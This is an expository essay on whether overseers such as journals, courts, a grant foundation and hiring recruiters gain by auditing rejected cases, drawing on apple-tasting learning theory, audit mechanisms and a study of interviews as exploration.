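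Jobs whose advertisements gave only "United States" as the location were nearly always remote, regardless of the rest of the text. Changing the model's labels to mark all of these jobs as remote cut the misses in the same 350 records from 62 to 28, while false positives rose from 8 to 12. Misses then accounted for about half of the bias, but the interval, from 13% to 84%, was too wide to tell which kind of error contributed more to the bias.

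Some of the study's results also support the defenders. About 28,500 of the advertisements had no flag and no keyword related to remote work. The readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, so the true share is probably below 0.9%. Most of the rejected pile therefore held almost no remote jobs, and the misses were concentrated in the rest.

Farahat worked out when false positives would do more harm than misses. Suppose only 3% of items are good and the screen misses half of them. If the missed items are like the ones it catches, they cause as much bias as the false positives only when there are about 33 misses for every false positive. If they differ from the caught ones by half the effect the researcher wants to measure, 1.4 misses per false positive are enough. These ratios concern errors in an estimated average. A foundation that wants to fund good programmes loses something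 with every large improvement it misses, even if its averages are right.

Researchers who read only the flagged items can't tell how many they missed. In an earlier study of job advertisements in San Diego, researchers drew 1,000 at random and read the 26 that their classifier had flagged as remote. Nine of these were not remote, and the researchers corrected their estimates accordingly, but nobody read the other 974 to check for remote jobs the classifier had missed.

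Someone who rereads a rejected manuscript or grant proposal knowing that it later succeeded may find merits that weren't clear at the time. A comparison using job advertisements suggests this risk. Farahat read 200 advertisements, first with the salaries visible and then with them hidden, and the link between a job seeming remote and paying more was about three times as strong in the first reading. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

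### How closely these cases resemble the rule

None of these fields follows the rule exactly, and they depart from it in different places:

| Setting | First screen | Costly check | How anyone learned about the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Editor's first reading | Peer review | Other journals published the paper, or people cited it unpublished |
| Courts | Judge's decision | None before release | Lenient judges released similar defendants |
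| Hospitals | Doctor's first impression | Diagnostic test | The illness sometimes became apparent later |
| Job advertisements | Language model's label | A careful reading | Readers also sampled the unflagged pile |

The job advertisements come closest in form, because the usual check covers only what falls above a line. But nobody writes an advertisement to get it flagged, whereas an applicant wants the grant. Authors want to get published too, and Paine and Fox suspect that many aim too high. Even so, an editor reads the paper and doesn't have to rely on a figure from the author. So these studies measure what a screen loses through honest noise and blind spots, but they can't show whether proposers who expect to fall short of a bar become careless about their claims.

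Comparisons with a default are also rare. A journal with limited space has to leave out one paper to print another, so a rejected paper is a missed improvement only if it was better than the weakest paper printed instead. A judge has no such limit, because releasing one harmless defendant doesn't prevent the release of another. The foundation can likewise approve one proposal without rejecting another when each school district has its own decision, but when all the applicants compete for a single grant, it has to choose among them as a journal does.

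The studies disagree partly because they differ in how selective the screening was and how common good items were. The medical journals accepted 6% of submissions, and at that rate even a fairly good screen would reject many excellent papers. In the ecology survey, almost two-thirds of the papers had got into the first journal they were sent to, so there were fewer rejections to get wrong. Remote jobs were uncommon, so most jobs in the unflagged pile were not remote, even though the pile held more than half of the remote jobs.

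The defenders are largely right that a typical rejected item deserves its rejection. Ecology and economics editors showed real skill in screening manuscripts before outside review, and the readers of the job advertisements found no missed jobs in the largest part of the unflagged pile. In settings like these, an overseer that picked a rejected proposal at random would probably waste the check. The critics' case is stronger for groups whose merits the first screen ignored or discounted, such as manuscripts by prolific economists and remote jobs with long descriptions. For the job advertisements, the location line, which was already in the data, identified many of the missed jobs.

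## Whether it pays to check some of the rejected

Checking a rejected proposal may show that it is better than the default, in which case the overseer can adopt it. The check also gives the overseer evidence about the other rejected proposals. For the foundation's applicants, who are honest but mistaken, the expected gain from adopting better proposals doesn't cover the cost of the check at the price that makes a bar of 1 correct. The case for checking some of the rejected therefore depends mostly on whether the evidence would change what the overseer does.

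### What a single check is worth

Because the foundation can refuse a programme after checking it, a check is worth the average true gain, with every negative value counted as zero. If an applicant claims s, the true gain follows a bell curve with a mean of s/2 and a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. The average works out as

value of a check = (s/2) × Φ(s/√2) + 0.71 × φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve below z, and φ(z) is its height there. For a claim of 1 this is 0.5 × 0.760 + 0.707 × 0.311, or 0.60. In other words, the programme has a 76% chance of beating the default, and its average gain is 0.79 when it does.

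| Claim | Chance of beating the default | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10 |
| −0.37 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |

A check is worth more when the claim is higher, so the best bar is the claim at which a check is worth exactly what it costs. That bar is 1 if a check costs 0.60 and 0 if it costs 0.28. If a check costs 0.20, the foundation should check even programmes whose applicants say they are 0.37 worse than the default. If it kept its bar at 1 instead, its net gain would be 182 units per 1,000 proposals rather than 245.

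If applicants knew their gains exactly, the bar would equal the cost of a check, as it does for a default of known value. Noise lowers the bar when that cost is below about 0.39, because a check may reveal a gain that the applicant didn't know about. Above that cost, noise raises the bar, because half of any claim is probably error.

Suppose the foundation checked all 1,000 proposals and adopted every improvement. It would gain 399 units before the cost of checking. The 240 proposals with claims above the bar account for 230 of these units, which leaves 169 among the 760 rejected, or 0.22 per check. Each check costs 0.60, so the foundation is right not to check the rejected proposals, even though 38% of them are better than the default. Finding one missed improvement would take 2.6 checks on average and cost 1.58 units, for a gain of 0.58.

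These figures assume that the foundation never adopts a programme unchecked. If applicants stayed honest whatever it did, it could adopt every programme with a positive claim, check nobody and gain 282 units per 1,000 proposals. That is far more than the 86 it gains with a bar of 1 when each check costs 0.60. It can't do this safely, because then every applicant would have a reason to claim a positive gain. Part of what the foundation spends on checks above the bar therefore serves to deter lies, and checking rejected proposals does little to deter them.

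### When information about the pile is worth buying

The figure of 0.22 depends on whether the pattern among the winners continues below the bar. In the second population described earlier, where the true gain falls off more steeply below the bar, checking a rejected proposal is worth only 0.07 on average. The foundation's files look the same in both cases, but a random audit could show which case applies.

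When a check costs 0.60, the right bar is 1 in both populations, so paying for an audit to tell them apart would not change what the foundation does. But suppose evaluators become cheaper and a check costs 0.20. The foundation should then lower its bar to −0.37 in the first population but only to 0.54 in the second. Using 0.54 in the first population would lose it about 27 units a year per 1,000 proposals, and using −0.37 in the second would lose it about 36.

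Auditing 5% of the rejected pile takes 38 checks, which cost 7.6 units at the new price. The foundation should expect to find about 14 good programmes among the 38 in the first population and 5 in the second. These numbers would usually vary by only two or three by chance, so one year's audit would normally be enough to choose the better bar. Any good programmes found would also offset some or all of the cost.

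Before any audit, an overseer can ask whether some plausible result would make it change its bar, its default or how it treats certain proposers. If so, the benefit of even a small audit may be many times the effort it takes, because the overseer keeps using what it learns. An audit can also reach good proposers whom the overseer stopped checking after a bad start, as in the hot stove effect.

### What 38 audits can show

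If 38% of the rejected pile is good, the standard error of the estimate from 38 random audits is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 38) = 0.079

so the audit gives 38%, give or take 8 percentage points. The number of missed improvements is then 289, give or take about 60. Together with the 211 good winners already on file, this puts the share of good proposals that the foundation rejects at 58%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Without the audit, that share could be anything from 0 to 78%.

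An audit that picks every rejected proposal with equal probability isn't always the best design. Only 122 of the 760 rejected claims lie between 0.5 and 1, so 38 random audits would include about six of them. A foundation that is thinking of lowering its bar to 0.5 needs to know more about those. It could check 25 of the 122 and 13 of the other 638, choosing by lot within each group. To estimate the total, it would then give each audited proposal a weight equal to the inverse of its probability of selection, π:

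estimated missed improvements = sum of 1/π over the audited proposals that beat the default

Each good programme found near the bar would count as 4.9, and each one found further down as 49. A typical check would find 17 near the bar and 4 further down, giving an estimate of 279 good programmes. The standard error for the share of good programmes near the bar falls from about 19 points to 9, but the standard error for the whole pile rises from 8 to 11.

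Learning algorithms use the same weights. The algorithm in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) divides each loss it observes by the probability P of observing it, and counts unobserved losses as zero. This estimate is right on average, but for a loss ℓ the average of its square is ℓ²/P, so it becomes very unstable when P is small. The algorithm therefore makes some of its choices at random to keep P from getting too low. Under a strict bar, P is zero for every rejected claim, so no weight can make up for the missing checks.

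A small audit is least useful when missed improvements are rare. Suppose only 8 of the 760 rejected programmes beat the default. An audit of 38 would find none of them about two-thirds of the time. If it found one, the foundation would estimate that 20 of the rejected programmes beat the default. If it found none, the foundation couldn't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that as many as 56 did. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight, the foundation would need to check about 240 rejected proposals, as many as it checks above the bar.

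The same difficulty applies to large improvements. In the original example, about 50 of the rejected programmes have a true gain above 1, and 38 audits would find two or three of them. Several years of audits would give a better estimate if the applicants didn't change much over that time.

### Apple tasting

The theory of apple tasting concerns how quickly a learner can improve if only one of its two possible actions reveals the truth. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) describe the original problem from Helmbold and colleagues, in which a learner at a packing plant tastes apples to catch the bad ones. The plant can't sell a tasted apple, so tasting a good one wastes it, but an untasted bad one goes to market. Grant and Leslie compare this to a card company that can investigate suspicious payments at a cost but learns nothing immediately about those it lets through.

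Helmbold and colleagues started from a learner that gets feedback on every item. If it makes at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives, they can convert it into an apple taster whose average number of mistakes over T items is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. Suppose the learner tastes a random share p of the apples it would otherwise skip. It wastes at most pT tastes, and it makes about 1/p mistakes before noticing each flaw in its rule, or about M₋/p in total. The sum of pT and M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals the second term. With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 10, the learner should taste about 3% of the apples it would otherwise skip, and it may make about 630 mistakes of these two kinds, compared with 10 if it saw every answer.

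Raman and colleagues worked out which problems have this cost. If some rule available to the learner is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, the √T case can't occur. In one of their examples, all kinds of apple but one are good, so the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. In another, only one kind is good. A learner with full feedback still makes just one mistake, but an apple taster's mistakes may grow like √T, because it can't find the good kind without tasting many bad ones. An overseer whose default is hard to beat is closer to the second example.

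When no rule is always right, learning theorists measure regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. Raman and colleagues proved that regret also grows roughly like √T if the problem is learnable at all, which settled a question that Helmbold's group had left open. Grant and Leslie obtained a similar rate with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were real. So when the learner is unsure, it sometimes tastes even if its best guess is that tasting would be a waste.

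The learner doesn't have to choose at random, but it can make many more mistakes if it doesn't. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gave the first widely applicable method without random choices and showed that such a method can learn everything a randomised one can. If a perfect rule exists, the deterministic learner makes slightly more mistakes than a randomised one. If even the best rule makes about √T mistakes, the deterministic learner's mistakes can grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T. An opponent can work out in advance which apples it will skip, just as applicants could learn to anticipate audits on a fixed schedule.

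The order of the items matters too. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, published in November 2026, the learner sees the whole batch and chooses what to consider next, like a company deciding which applicants to interview. This adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Suppose the good proposals are exactly those above some unknown line. A foundation that starts with the highest claim and works down makes only one mistake, checking the first proposal below the line, before it stops. If an opponent chooses the order, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of proposals. When claims are noisy, no such line exists, and the paper's best rate is again about √n mistakes for n items.

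These results take the items as given, but applicants may change what they report. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) compares the learner with the best fixed policy it could have used if everyone had been truthful. If applicants arrive at random, the algorithm's regret still grows at about √T. If an opponent picks them, the regret bound is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features the learner sees. This is T^(2/3) with one feature and close to T with ten.

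How fast regret grows also depends on whether an audit can lead to adoption. In ordinary apple tasting, the action that reveals the truth is sometimes the right one anyway. Alon and colleagues compare this with a problem in which the learner can get information only through a separate action that always incurs a loss of one unit, and regret then grows like T^(2/3). An audit that the foundation runs purely for its records resembles that separate action, while one that can end with a grant is closer to apple tasting.

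| Growth of mistakes or regret | With 10,000 items | With 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large, and its rates describe the worst case, so a foundation can't use them to set its audit budget. They do suggest that if applicants stay the same, the foundation can audit a smaller and smaller share of the pile as its records grow, but shouldn't stop. If applicants change, old results become less useful, so the foundation would have to keep auditing at a higher rate.

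### Audits when the overseer doesn't know the distribution

The case for the favoured-agent mechanism assumed that the overseer knows how likely each value is. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) show in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that a few audits can replace that knowledge if the same proposers keep coming back. In their model, K proposers compete in each of T rounds for the same resource, such as computing time at a non-profit. Each proposer knows how much it would benefit that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to give the resource to whoever would benefit most. It can audit only the winner, and only after handing over the resource, which it can't take back.

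The overseer's one threat is to exclude a liar from all future rounds. A lie can gain a proposer at most 1 now. If the audit probability multiplied by what the proposer expects from future rounds is at least 1, lying doesn't pay. Proposers with a lot to lose therefore need few audits, and everyone needs more as the end approaches. The mechanism, called AdaAudit, works as follows:

1. The remaining proposers report their values, and the highest report wins if it reaches a minimum c.
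2. The overseer audits the winner with probability 4(1 + K²) / (c × q × rounds left), up to a maximum of 1, where q is its estimate of how often that proposer wins.
3. If the audit shows that the winner overstated its value, the overseer excludes it permanently and starts estimating everybody's q again.
4. Until the overseer has an estimate for a proposer, it audits every one of that proposer's wins. When it announces an estimate, any proposer may object, and an objection restarts the estimation.

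The last step works because errors in q hurt somebody. If q is too high, the overseer audits that proposer too rarely, and the proposer's rivals have a reason to object. If q is too low, the proposer faces too many audits and will object.

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total loss compared with always choosing the best proposer is at most K², however many rounds there are. The expected number of audits grows only like K³ log(T)/c. The proof requires one proposer whose value is always at least c, but the overseer doesn't have to know which one.

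Suppose two proposers each win half the time and c is 0.5. The audit probability is then 80 divided by the number of rounds left. The overseer needs about 470 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 840 in a million, not counting those it uses to estimate q. The total loss is at most 4 in either case. If the overseer instead made 470 audits in 10,000 rounds at a constant rate, the guarantee would be a loss of at most 43. However, the constant-rate guarantee holds in every equilibrium, whereas AdaAudit's holds in at least one.

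Some audits are unavoidable. Dai and colleagues show that if the expected number of audits stays below a certain constant, the loss can grow almost as fast as √T. Their mechanism still works when proposers can disguise their true value by a fixed amount during an audit, because everyone then exaggerates by that amount and the ranking stays the same.

AdaAudit never checks a rejected proposal. It doesn't need to, because its proposers know their own values, so an honest low report means the value is low. Honest mistakes would be a serious problem. In the foundation's example, 88% of the applicants that clear the bar have overestimated their gains, and a rule that excluded anyone who fell short of a claim would remove nearly all of them after one audit. The mechanism shows that an overseer can do without F when the danger is lying, but it doesn't help find good proposals that their own proposers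 underrate.

### Interviews as exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies a choice much like the foundation's. A large American company receives about 200 applications for each opening in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters read them and reject 95%. The company checks the rest by interviewing them, which takes up skilled employees' time but doesn't commit the company to hiring anyone. Only about 10% of those interviewed end up with a job there. The study uses data on 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019.

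They compared the recruiters with two algorithms that chose the same number of people to interview. One was an ordinary prediction model, which picked the applicants most likely to get a job if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus was larger for applicants with characteristics that were rare in the data, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, this algorithm ranked the one with rarer characteristics higher. Both algorithms started with the interviews from 2016 and 2017 and updated their predictions after every 100 later applicants.

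| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prediction model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose, so the researchers estimated these applicants' chances of success from similar ones who were interviewed, using inverse-probability weights. They could do this because recruiters don't apply a strict cutoff, which means everyone the algorithms picked had some chance of an interview. The method also assumes that recruiters don't act on information missing from the data. This is plausible here because recruiters never meet the applicants and see little more than the researchers did.

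These results are stronger evidence for better prediction than for exploration. Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, but the one that explored had a slightly lower success rate than the one that didn't. The two were about equal by the end of the 16 months, but the researchers found no evidence that either had learned much. One reason may be that an algorithm could learn from an applicant only if the company had interviewed that person too.

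Exploration helped in simulations where Li and colleagues raised the quality of one group during 2018 until every member would have got a job if interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner because it was already interviewing some people from that group. The ordinary model eventually caught up, but took longest when it had rarely chosen people from the improving group. An overseer with plenty of old data and a stable pool of proposers may therefore gain little from exploration, while one that faces a changing pool could, without exploration, go on rejecting a newly good group for a long time.

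### Cost, harm and incentives

Random audits cost something every year, while their benefit is uncertain. At 0.60 per check, the 38 audits cost the foundation 22.8 units and bring in 8.4 from the good programmes they find. The difference of about 14 units is a sixth of its yearly net gain. If the foundation has a fixed number of checks, it has to raise its bar from 1 to about 1.18 to free 38 of them, and it then loses about 16 units. It could reduce the loss by auditing only every few years, or by stopping once the answer no longer affected any decision.

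A more serious objection applies when the only way to learn about a case is to accept it. A lender would have to make some of the loans it normally refuses, and some borrowers wouldn't repay. A court that released defendants at random might expose other people to crime. But some overseers can check a case without accepting it. The foundation checks before it commits, and the company in the hiring study can interview someone without offering a job, so they risk only the time and money spent on the check.

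Checking a claim isn't always clearly separate from acting on it. A biopsy can show whether a man has cancer without committing him to treatment, but it is invasive, and a man with a low test result has less to gain from it. A foundation may also learn little from documents and have to pay for a pilot in real classrooms. It could limit the harm by keeping pilots small and excluding proposals that look dangerous. It would then have to admit that it knows nothing about the excluded proposals, because their probability of selection is zero.

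Audits may also encourage weak applicants to apply, since an audit can lead to a grant. The effect is probably small at an audit rate of 5%. An applicant with a claim of 0 would have a 2.5% chance of a grant, which may not justify the paperwork. An audit rate this low also does little to encourage honesty. The applicant in the earlier example, whose honest claim is 0.8, has a 71% chance of success if they exaggerate and a 3.6% chance if they stay honest.

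The foundation could reduce the temptation to exaggerate near the bar by raising the probability of a check gradually, for instance steadily from 5% at a claim of 0.5 to 100% at a claim of 1.5. Adding 0.1 to a claim would then raise the chance of a check by at most 9.5 percentage points, whereas under a strict bar the same addition can raise the chance from zero to 100%. Every claim above 0.5 would also have a known, positive probability of being checked, so the foundation could use the results to estimate what it missed in that range. A large exaggeration would still be worthwhile, so the gradual increase doesn't replace penalties.

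A subtler problem is that the audit measures how applicants behave under the present bar. Valdrighi and colleagues use a set-up for performative prediction in which the decision-maker announces its rule and the population then responds. If applicants who expect to miss the bar are careless with their figures, as those in the second population may be, an audit would correctly find their claims unreliable. But if the foundation lowered its bar, the same applicants would expect a check and might take more care. In that case, the audit would have understated the benefit of a lower bar.

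### Random audits, a varying bar and rotating reviewers

An overseer can also learn about rejected proposals by applying a lower bar to some of them, or by assigning them at random to reviewers who differ in strictness. The next table compares versions that need about the same number of extra checks per 1,000 proposals. The net cost assumes that each check costs 0.60 and that the foundation adopts any improvement it finds.

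| Method | Extra checks | Net cost | Rejected claims it reaches | Missed improvements out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 5% of the rejected at random | 38 | 14 | All | 0 of 289 |
| Use a bar of 0.5 for a random third of proposals | 41 | 4 | From 0.5 to 1 | 204 of 289 |
| Send a random 15% to a reviewer with a bar of 0 | 39 | 7 | From 0 to 1 | 125 of 289 |

The varying bar is cheapest because it concentrates on claims that are almost worth checking anyway. It works well for deciding whether to lower the bar a little. Its 41 checks would estimate the share of good programmes between 0.5 and 1 to within about 7 points, but the foundation would still have to guess about everything below 0.5. Only the random audit can estimate the share of good programmes in the whole pile.

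The foundation can also learn how applicants respond to the bar if it varies the bar between them and tells each one which bar applies before it submits a claim. Applicants with a bar of 0.5 would then know, when preparing their figures, that a claim of 0.8 will lead to a check. If the foundation draws the bar secretly afterwards, it learns only about claims written for the old bar. Changing the bar for everyone from one year to the next is less reliable, because applicants may differ between years for other reasons.

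Rotating reviewers may cost nothing extra if an organisation already has strict and lenient ones and only needs to assign cases at random. At the company Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted 50% more interviews than one at the 25th. This difference let the researchers estimate what happened to applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those the exploring algorithm had placed in the top half and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. The margins of error overlap, but neither figure is far below the 10% average for all interviews, which suggests that the strict recruiters were turning away many people nearly as good as those they chose.

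The random assignment also allowed a test, which a varying bar can't provide, of whether recruiters could recognise good applicants from details missing in the data. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters couldn't. But reviewers may disagree about what makes a proposal good, not just how good it has to be, and then a lenient reviewer's extra cases aren't simply the next ones below a strict reviewer's bar. Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient recruiters ranked applicants similarly. An overseer whose reviewers ranked proposals very differently would learn more from a random audit, where the selection doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.
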